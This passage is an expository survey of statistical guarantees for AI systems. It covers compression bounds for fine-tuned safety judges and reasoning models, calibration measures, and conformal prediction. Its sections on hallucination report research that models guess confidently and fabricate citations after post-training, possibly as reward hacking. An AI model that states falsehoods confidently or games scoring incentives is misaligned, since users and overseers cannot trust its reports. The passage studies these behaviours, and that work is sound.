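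Training then proceeds as usual on all the labelled examples. Quantisation then rounds each trained number to one of a few values. Converting a rounded number back requires a scale, and the standard scheme gives each layer its own 16-bit scale. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which has 32 layers, the weights take 64 bits at two bits per number, and the scales take 512. Lamb and colleagues introduce a variant called LoRA-GT, in which all layers share one scale, reducing the total from 576 bits to 80. They compress the result with a general-purpose program and keep the shorter version. Finally, they run the rounded judge once over the training examples to get its empirical risk, and put that and the description length into the bound.

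We can calculate the margin for an 80-bit description by hand. The encoder first writes the description's length to mark where the description ends, using a code that needs no end marker of its own. The number 80 has seven binary digits. The Elias delta code that Lamb uses takes five bits to encode the seven and six more for the digits after the first, which is always 1. The full description therefore takes 80 + 11 = 91 bits. (The real descriptions also include the random seed and a few bits to record which settings were used.) With δ = 0.05, the numerator in the Occam bound is 91 × 0.693 + 3.0, or about 66. Egida, the smallest of the four benchmarks, has 792 training examples, which gives a margin of √(66/1,584), or 0.20. BeaverTails, the largest, has 300,567, which gives a margin of about 0.01.

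The actual certificates come from a tighter version of this bound. Like the exact binomial calculation for test sets, it gives a smaller margin when the error rate is well below one half. For example, if the 80-bit judge had a training error of 17% on Egida, the Occam bound would certify an error of at most 37.4%, and the tighter bound 36.0%. The table gives Lamb's results for 0-1 loss at 95% confidence, as ranges over the five base models. The test errors are for the rounded judges.

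| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA, test error | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA-GT, certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

Ordinary LoRA got a vacuous bound every time, even on BeaverTails, where its descriptions took 0.8 million to 28 million bits. Even the shortest of these implies a margin of about 96 points. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate for every model and benchmark, both for 0-1 loss and for the Brier score, a loss for reported probabilities. The size of the base model mattered much less than the length of the change's description. On BeaverTails, the certificates of 0.169 to 0.226 are close to the measured error, which is impressive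 for a bound computed on the training data. On Egida, they are only moderately better than the 50% error expected from a coin toss.

LoRA-GT is less accurate than ordinary LoRA. On BeaverTails, its error rate was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. Lamb and colleagues call the loss of accuracy generally slight, but on Aegis the smaller Llama Guard's error rate rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. They attribute most of the loss to training so few parameters, and less of it to the rounding.

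Rounding to fewer bits keeps the margin smaller but raises the error on the training data. With two bits, each number can only be −1, 0 or 1 times the scale, and across 60 trained adaptations this raised the training error by 6.5 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for four bits. In the 32-layer example, four bits per number would add 6.2 points to the margin at 792 examples, but only 0.3 at 300,567. This fits their finding that two bits gave better certificates on the two small benchmarks and four bits on the two large ones.

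### Models that write answers

A judge gives one of two verdicts, but most uses of language models involve longer text. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) covers models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. AI companies widely use this method to make models better at mathematics and programming.

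A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The bounds so far assumed that a given model has a fixed loss on a given case. Here the loss is random, and its distribution depends on the model's weights. There are far too many possible answers to average the loss over all of them.

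Zhu solves this by separating the randomness from the model. At each step the model computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary sampling picks a token with probability proportional to exp(s). The Gumbel-max method gives the same probabilities. For each token it draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, adds −ln(−ln U) to the score, and picks the token with the highest total. This is the token with the smallest value of −ln U / exp(s). That value behaves like a random waiting time with rate exp(s), and among several such waiting times, each is the shortest with probability proportional to its rate.

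Someone can therefore draw all the noise for a whole answer in advance, as a long table of random numbers. Given the prompt, the table and the weights, the text is completely determined. The tables come from the same distribution whatever the model, so a prompt with its table is an ordinary random case, and the Occam argument applies again. For m training problems with k sampled answers each, and a description of C bits, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

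(1 + 1/√k) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The term 2 ln C accounts for stating the length of the description. The factor 1 + 1/√k accounts for the randomness of the answers and equals 1.125 with k = 64 answers per problem.

The bound depends only on the final model, so the process of finding that model can use any amount of capacity. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary LoRA to make a "teacher". They then trained a "student", which used TinyLoRA with 3,984 adjustable numbers, to match the teacher's token probabilities on texts the student had written, and rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five levels. Training the student directly on the problems, without a teacher, lowered the certified accuracy by 15 points on average.

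The next table shows the description lengths and the margins their formula gives at 95% confidence. Each margin includes 2.2 points to account for scoring a random 4,096 of the training problems rather than all of them.

| Task | Training problems | Description, bits | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
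| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These agree with the gaps of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between certified and measured accuracy. The certified accuracies were also 9 to 51 points higher than the measured accuracy of the unadapted base model, so the training must have taught the model something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. Some of what it learned may be as modest as putting its answer in a box, since an answer to a general-knowledge question counted as right only in that form.

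### Certifying the original model

These certificates cover the compressed model, which is usually the less accurate one. Ordinary LoRA made fewer test errors than LoRA-GT in all 20 pairings of base model and benchmark, but ordinary LoRA has no useful certificate. Zhu's student models kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and the certificates don't extend to the teachers. A company that certifies the small version and releases the large one has no guarantee for the model it releases.

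One remedy is a bound that applies to the unmodified network. In 2025 Than and Phan proposed one that depends on dividing the space of possible inputs into regions. According to Bazinet and colleagues, it is vacuous as originally computed. They got it below 100% by choosing the regions with separate data, but the bound on error was still 86.6% for a handwritten-digit classifier whose test error was 0.5%. On CIFAR10 the bound was 90.6%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

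Bazinet's own remedy keeps the compressed model as a surrogate. Whenever the original model f is wrong, either the surrogate h is wrong too or the two give different answers. So

R(f) ≤ R(h) + the probability that f and h disagree.

A compression bound limits R(h). To limit the disagreement between the two models, we can run both on fresh inputs and apply the exact binomial bound to the number of inputs on which their answers differ. These inputs don't need labels, because we only compare the models' answers with each other, and unlabelled data are usually easy to get. The original model can have any architecture and be trained in any way.

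For the digit classifier, a compressed surrogate with a certified error of 2.45% gave a certificate of 3.45% for the original, at 99% confidence. On CIFAR10, the surrogate's certificate was 20.2% and the original's was 35.1%, although the original's test error was only 5.8%. Much of this looseness is unavoidable. If the surrogate is wrong on 15% of inputs and the original on 6%, they must disagree on at least 9%. The bound adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, so it can't be lower than 24%. If the original's error stays the same, each additional point of surrogate error raises that minimum by two points.

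The results are weaker still for language models. When GPT-2, an early language model, classified product reviews, its certified loss was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.18, while its measured loss was 0.010. The disagreement bound is more useful on its own, as a limit on how much worse a compressed copy of a model can be. That limit was about 2 points for copies of GPT-2 and a smaller model, DistilBERT, with each weight rounded to four bits.

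### The base model as a given

Putting the base model inside the decoder makes short descriptions possible. An 80-bit change can produce a good judge only because the base model, with its billions of parameters, can already recognise dangerous text. The bound therefore measures how much the adaptation learned from the new examples, but doesn't explain why the base model generalises.

The base model must also be independent of the examples. It can have learned from similar text, but if it learned from these very examples, the prior depends on the data and the theorem doesn't apply. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that their benchmarks were part of the base models' training data, but the benchmarks are public and could have been included without their knowledge. The risk is greater for Zhu's general-knowledge problems because some come from collections that had been online for years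 before Qwen3.5-4B appeared. This is a reason to use new data, but the problem isn't specific to compression bounds, since a held-out test drawn from the same collections would have the same weakness.

The unchanged base model is also a baseline for comparison. It needs no description, so Hoeffding's inequality gives it a margin of 4.3 points on 792 examples, compared with 20.4 for the 80-bit adaptation. The adaptation must therefore reduce error on those examples by more than 16 points to get the better certificate. With 300,567 examples, it needs to reduce error by only 0.8 points.

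### What a compression bound adds to a held-out test

For approving one finished model, a held-out test is usually simpler and gives a tighter bound. An appendix to Zhu's paper shows that the description length drops out of the bound when the evaluation problems were not used to choose the model. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 answers to each, the margin is 2.4 points instead of 6 to 11. Those problems amount to less than 1% of the smallest training set in the study, and the same test could also certify the more accurate teacher.

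Compression bounds seem more useful when labels are scarce, since every example can be used for both training and the certificate. Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with test-set bounds while holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the data. Their certificates were tighter when the test set was very small, by up to 27 points on Egida. But the test-set bounds became tighter when about 10% of the data was held out on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis. On Egida, 10% is only 79 examples. An ordinary LoRA judge with a 10% error rate on those examples would get a Hoeffding bound of about 24%, compared with at least 36% for LoRA-GT. Compression bounds become much looser when n is small, which is also when holding out examples for a test hurts most.

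Bazinet's experiments support the same conclusion. To get a good compressed surrogate for CIFAR10, they trained a network on half the data, then fitted a tiny adaptation on the other half and computed the bound there. The adaptation improved the network marginally at best, so the certificate was close to a test on the second half. Their tightest certificates for the original models, 1.8% on digits and 17.4% on CIFAR10, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the labelled examples and tested on the rest.

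Lamb and colleagues argue that a test-set bound gives no insight into why a model generalises, because it is the same for a thousand-bit adaptation and a million-bit one if their test errors are equal. They are right, and a compression bound does give a reason in advance to expect the model to do well on new cases. But their finding that shorter descriptions come with tighter certificates is weaker support than it looks, because the length is part of the formula. The longest descriptions had the lowest test errors. When they used the certificate to choose among nine settings for the smaller Llama Guard, the average test error was 21.7%, slightly worse than the 20.9% they got using a validation set.

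The clearest practical benefit is that engineers can reuse the data. A compression bound holds for every model the decoder can produce, so they can look at the results and try again as often as they like, provided that the description records every choice the data influenced. Recording which of a thousand settings they chose takes at most 10 bits. An instruction to the judge adds no bits if it was written before looking at the examples, but one written afterward can add many. At 8 bits per character, a 200-character instruction written afterward would give a margin of 84 points on Egida and 4.3 on BeaverTails.

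Suppose the messaging company's engineers spend a month tuning their filter on the same 1,000 messages. The union bound over every version they might have built gave a margin of 59 points after 99 scores. If the filter is an 80-bit adaptation of a fixed base model, the Occam bound gives a margin of 18 points, no matter how many scores they looked at. A fresh test on 1,000 messages gives 3.9 points, but only if they chose the filter before seeing the results.

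## When a system reports 90% confidence, is it right 90% of the time?

The bounds so far limit a filter's error rate over all messages. A moderator who sees the verdict "unsafe, 90%" also has a number that the model attached to that one message. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence p that it reports,

P( the answer is right | the reported confidence is p ) = p.

In other words, nine in ten of the verdicts it reports at 90% are right.

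*Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) uses "confidence" to mean how much weight a learner gives to incoming information, whereas calibration concerns only the confidence a system reports. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 20% chance that an account belongs to a spammer, and then gets a tip that it does. Ignoring the tip leaves the figure at 20%, and trusting it fully raises the figure to 100%. Under one simple rule, trusting it halfway gives 60%. For a neural network, the number of training steps on an example plays the same role as the moderator's trust in the tip.

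### A reliability table

Suppose the messaging company checks 100 of its filter's verdicts and groups them by reported confidence.

| Reported confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 0 |
| 85% | 20 | 19 | 95% | 10 |
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the verdicts. Here it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 10 points.

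Real models report values such as 87.3%, so engineers group nearby values into bins, and the ECE depends on which bins they choose. If we merge the two lower rows and the two upper rows, the ECE of the same verdicts falls to 6 points. With a single bin, it falls to 2 points, the difference between the average confidence of 81% and the accuracy of 79%. Wide bins hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within each bin.

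Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few cases. If a perfectly calibrated model reports 90% on ten verdicts, the share it gets right will differ from 90% by 7 points on average, compared with 0.8 points for 1,000 verdicts. A perfectly calibrated filter that reported the confidences in the table would have an ECE of about 6 points by chance, so much of the 10-point ECE could be luck. The last row is harder to explain by chance, because if those 40 verdicts each had a 95% chance of being right, the probability of 32 or fewer being correct would be below one in a thousand.

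A bin fixed in advance is a small held-out test, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 1,000 held-out verdicts in the bin, the margin is again 3.9 points.

### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the reported confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

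q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

When every answer in a row has the same reported confidence, the Brier score splits into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error + a(1 − a) − resolution.

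Here a is the overall accuracy. The calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between each row's share right and a, so it measures how well the reports separate good verdicts from bad ones. For the table, the score is 0.0130 + 0.1659 − 0.0094 = 0.1695.

A second filter that gave the same verdicts but always reported 79%, the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated on them, and its Brier score of 0.1659 would be slightly better than the first filter's. But its reports would not help a moderator decide which verdicts to check. A moderator with time to review 20 verdicts would find about four errors by picking at random, and seven by picking the ones that the first filter reported at 55%. If the first filter kept its groups but reported the observed share of correct verdicts in each, its Brier score would improve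 to 0.1565.

### Temperature scaling

Recalibration changes a model's reported confidence without changing its answers. The best-known method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that miscalibration had worsened even as classification error fell.

A classifier gives each class a probability proportional to exp(z), where z is the class's score, just as a language model does for tokens. Temperature scaling divides every score by a single number T. Engineers freeze the model's weights, choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a labelled validation set, and use it for all later inputs. With only two classes whose scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 95.3% before scaling. Setting T = 2 reduces the difference to 1.5 and the probability to 81.8%.

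Dividing every score by the same positive number T leaves the highest score highest, so this method cannot reduce accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as the simplest and most effective of its kind. But a single number can't repair every error. The filter in the table is underconfident at 55% and 85% and overconfident at 95%, and any T above 1 lowers all its reports, including those that are already too low. Fitting T also guarantees nothing by itself, so the company still has to test the rescaled reports on fresh data.

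### Calibration within groups

A calibrated model can mislead the same people repeatedly. Suppose five-sixths of the verdicts reported at 90% confidence concern messages in standard English, and 95% of these are right. The rest concern messages in one dialect, and only 65% of these are right. Overall, exactly 90% of the verdicts are right, but users of the dialect can't rely on the reported confidence.

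Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to address this problem. The company lists groups of messages, which may overlap, such as messages in a dialect, messages from new accounts and messages longer than 100 words. Let f(x) be the model's probability that message x is unsafe, and let y be 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The model is multicalibrated to within α if, for every group S on the list and every reported value v,

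| average of y over messages in S with f(x) = v, minus v | ≤ α.

In practice, the definition exempts combinations of group and value that are too rare to measure.

The algorithm starts with any model and rounds its reports to a grid of values. It looks for a group and a value where the gap exceeds α, shifts the reports for those messages by the gap, and repeats until no such gap remains. Ignoring the effect of rounding, shifting the reports for a share w of all messages by a gap g lowers the Brier score by wg². The score starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so if every correction affects at least a share γ of messages, the algorithm makes at most 1/(γα²) corrections.

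Multicalibration's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. Suppose the company wants to audit a finished model on 100 groups and ten reported values, or 1,000 combinations. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, measuring every gap to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 2,100 messages per combination. If the rarest combination accounts for 1% of messages, the company needs roughly 212,000 labelled messages. Ordinary calibration would take about 12,000 if the ten values were equally common. The number of messages needed per combination grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, so most of the extra data is needed because some combinations are rare. Repairing the model takes more data than auditing it, because each correction depends on the results of earlier ones. Multicalibration also doesn't protect groups left off the list.

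### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model's token probabilities are one source of confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" is a natural measure of confidence in answer B. In free text, the model assigns a probability to each wording, so the probability of a single answer is split among wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Users can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a rival kind of model, objects that the reply is generated text, learned from how people express confidence and not from how often they are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives this objection some support. It reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether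 or not they are right, and that their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence does. A model that states its confidence poorly may still have better information internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from a model's internal activity and steers the stated confidence to match it. The method reduced calibration error in every model evaluated in the paper.

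The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If it judged them inconsistent, the system replied "I don't know". The figures below are calculated from the paper's published scores.

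| Model | Single answer, right / wrong | After agreement check, right / wrong | Right among answers given after check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 63% |

Agreement removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it is still weak evidence on hard questions because a model can make the same mistake twice.

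### Measurements on recent models

The same experiment comes close to answering this section's question. Kalai and colleagues also told the models that declining to answer would earn 90% of the credit for a right answer, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 90% sure. All four models scored worse than if they had declined every question, so fewer than 90% of the answers they gave were right. The same happened with a 75% threshold.

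ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured stated confidence directly. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, with 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of exact words from books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. Guessing at random among the four options and reporting 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

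| Model or person | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their actual chance of being right. Almost all of Flash-Lite's reported confidence levels were near 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions.

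ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the model with the lowest Brier score the best calibrated, but the score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so reporting 82.7% every time would have given it a score of 0.143. The volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right, and the same strategy would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's reports therefore cut the score by half, while Gemini's cut it by only 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so its reports also needed correction.

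A language model's calibration can change considerably during post-training, when its makers adjust it with examples and feedback. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. If the model gave too much probability to some set of texts, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so training would tend to remove the error. Post-training has no such built-in correction. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an ECE of 0.7 points on multiple-choice questions before post-training and 7.4 points after it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), one likely cause is that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones.

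Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, measured a related effect by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. The experiment didn't measure calibration, because it didn't record how confident the models were.

### Does the scoring reward guessing?

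Kalai and colleagues first argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring language models encourages hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Their argument has two parts, one about pretraining and one about evaluation.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first turns a language model into a classifier that separates valid statements from errors. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper proves that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus a term for miscalibration and another that is small when there are many more plausible errors than valid statements. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so the classifier can't learn them from other examples. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the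 birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 answers and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The cautious model says "I don't know" 40 times and scores 60. The guessing model expects 12 more right answers and 28 wrong ones, so its expected score is 72. If every wrong answer loses a point, that falls to 44, below the cautious model's 60. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), so with no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

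Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and declined to answer the rest, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, which they call an open rubric. When they told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed more and its accuracy was higher than o4-mini's, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

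Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply in *Incentives or Ontology?* that incentives can't fix the cause. In their view, a language model continues patterns of text and has no representation of what it knows, so it can't tell when to abstain. They recommend an external program that checks each claim against a database of facts and blocks those that fail. Such a check is useful where a suitable database exists. But their claim that a model can't tell when to abstain is hard to reconcile with the SimpleQA results, in which GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions and, by declining, made far fewer errors than o4-mini. Even if "I don't know" is only another learned pattern, a model can learn to produce it at useful times.

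The two sides also use "calibrated" differently from the rest of this section. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the study, says in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* that hallucinations are inevitable because models are "calibrated to a limited dataset". The theorem reconciles these statements because it covers models whose probabilities for whole texts match the training data. A model that abstains instead of inventing birthdays no longer matches that data, though its stated confidence can still be perfectly calibrated.

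Open rubrics have practical limits. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests document-retrieval systems without telling them the penalty for wrong answers, to measure the behaviour customers get. Graders also have to decide what counts as an abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), two scores for the open model OLMo 3 at a 75% threshold differed by 0.309, and 0.273 of that came from the rule for recognising an abstention.

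Even if scoring rewards hallucinations, it may not have caused the ones we see today. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting, but found no such pattern. Asking for citations did increase fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones, but that could also be because post-trained models follow instructions better. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

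## Can a system's answers be given a guaranteed error rate?

Conformal prediction, unlike recalibration, comes with a guarantee that holds however good or bad the model is. The system returns a set of candidate answers instead of one answer with a confidence attached, and the user decides in advance how often the set may miss the true answer. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s. Its most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs only a trained model and some labelled cases not used to train it.

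### Ranking a new case among old ones

Suppose the messaging company's filter now sorts messages into four classes: harmless, spam, threat and weapons instructions. The company accepts an error rate α of 10% and collects n labelled messages for calibration. It then takes four steps.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits message x badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
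2. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration message.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new message, return every answer whose score is at most q.

With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the filter returns every class with a probability of at least 20%. If the model rates a message 55% harmless, 30% threat, 12% spam and 3% weapons instructions, the filter returns the set {harmless, threat}.

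The proof of coverage uses only ranks. The score of the new message's true answer is ranked together with the 999 calibration scores. If all 1,000 cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the true answer exactly when that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. For other values of n and α, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), and ties can only raise it. For 90% coverage with fewer than nine calibration messages, the required rank is beyond the end of the list, so the filter must return all four classes.

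The proof does not require an accurate model. Random scores would include each class 90% of the time, giving 90% coverage with sets that average 3.6 of the four classes. For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. A very accurate model can produce empty sets. If the filter's top answer is right on 95% of messages, exactly 90% coverage is possible only if at least 5% of the sets are empty. The company can add the top answer to each empty set, which can only raise coverage.

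### The luck of one calibration set

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over messages. But the company calibrates once and applies the same threshold to millions of messages, so its long-run coverage is fixed by the 999 messages it happened to collect.

If messages are i.i.d. and no scores tie, coverage varies between calibration sets in a known way. The share of the population that scores below each calibration message is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 900th smallest of these 999 shares. It therefore follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Most calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, and about 49% of them give less than 90%. With only 99 calibration messages, the standard deviation would be 3 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*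 (2026) describes the usual guarantee as controlling only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives unusually low coverage.

A company that wants a guarantee for its own threshold can use the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th. It can then be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 90%. This stronger claim requires i.i.d. data, because it relies on the Beta distribution, and exchangeability is only enough for the average.

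### Coverage of 90% with 58% for one group

Suppose the filter's sets contain the true class for 98% of messages in standard English and 58% of messages in one dialect. If 80% of messages are in standard English and 20% are in the dialect, total coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. The guarantee holds, but 84% of the misses are on messages in the dialect.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's change in blood pressure. The ranges could be right 95% of the time overall and wrong for every patient under 25, because the ordinary guarantee, called marginal coverage, holds only on average over inputs. Patients would prefer conditional coverage, in which the probability of covering the true answer is at least 1 − α (here 95%) for every individual input x.

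Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) and Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) showed that no useful method can promise conditional coverage for every distribution. Take any message x and any label y, however absurd. For example, x could be "see you at lunch" and y could be "weapons instruction". Imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that, with a tiny probability ε, the next message is exactly x and its correct label is y. If x has probability zero in our world, then x always has the label y in the second world. A method with conditional coverage must therefore include y in its set for x at least 1 − α of the time in the second world.

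But n messages from the second world contain no copy of x with probability at least 1 − nε, and such a sample looks like one from our world. The method must therefore include y in our world too, with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the method must include every possible answer to every message with probability at least 1 − α. A random rule that returns all four classes 90% of the time and none otherwise would do as well. For numerical predictions such as blood pressure, the ranges have infinite length on average.

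The proof applies when no single input has positive probability. Some messages recur, but nearly the same argument works for any message much rarer than one in n. Statisticians can avoid this result by assuming that similar inputs have similar answers, but conditional coverage then holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the assumption is true.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage only in groups that make up at least a certain share of the population. If the company wants 90% coverage in every group that makes up a fifth or more of its messages, it can simply aim for 98% overall. Even if all the misses fell on one such group, they would be at most a tenth of it. This makes the sets much larger, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method valid for all distributions can do essentially better.

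The company can get useful guarantees for groups it names in advance. If the groups don't overlap, it can compute a separate threshold for each one, and the rank argument then applies within each group. If 199 of the 999 messages are in the dialect, the dialect's threshold is the 180th smallest of their scores, and its coverage has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Dialect users then get 90% coverage, but their sets are larger. The company can also compute a separate threshold for each true label, which protects coverage for rare classes such as threats.

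For overlapping groups, *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a condition that uses weights. Choose a function h(x) and require that, on average,

h(x) × ( 1 if the set contains the true answer, otherwise 0, minus (1 − α) ) = 0.

If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the condition means that the group's coverage is exactly 1 − α. As with multicalibration, the guarantee holds only for the functions on the list.

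### Guarantees for other kinds of error

Missing the true class entirely is only one kind of error. Suppose each message can break several rules at once, and the company cares about the share of broken rules that the filter overlooks. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, handles any loss that is at most B and never rises when the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the level of caution, so that a higher λ flags more rules, and let R̂(λ) be the average loss on n calibration cases. The method picks the lowest λ for which

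( n R̂(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α, provided that the most cautious setting always meets the target. For n = 999, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average loss on the calibration messages must be at most 9.91%.

The proof starts with a hypothetical λ, the lowest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. This λ doesn't depend on the order of the cases, so by exchangeability the new case's expected loss is at most α. The actual rule uses the largest possible loss, B, in place of the new case's unknown loss, so its λ is at least as cautious as the hypothetical one. More caution can't increase the loss, so the bound still holds. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction.

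Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the guarantee on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the outline missed, and the target was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for evaluation, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The guarantee held on average, but the loss must have exceeded 10% on many individual splits, partly because 781 images give only a rough measurement.

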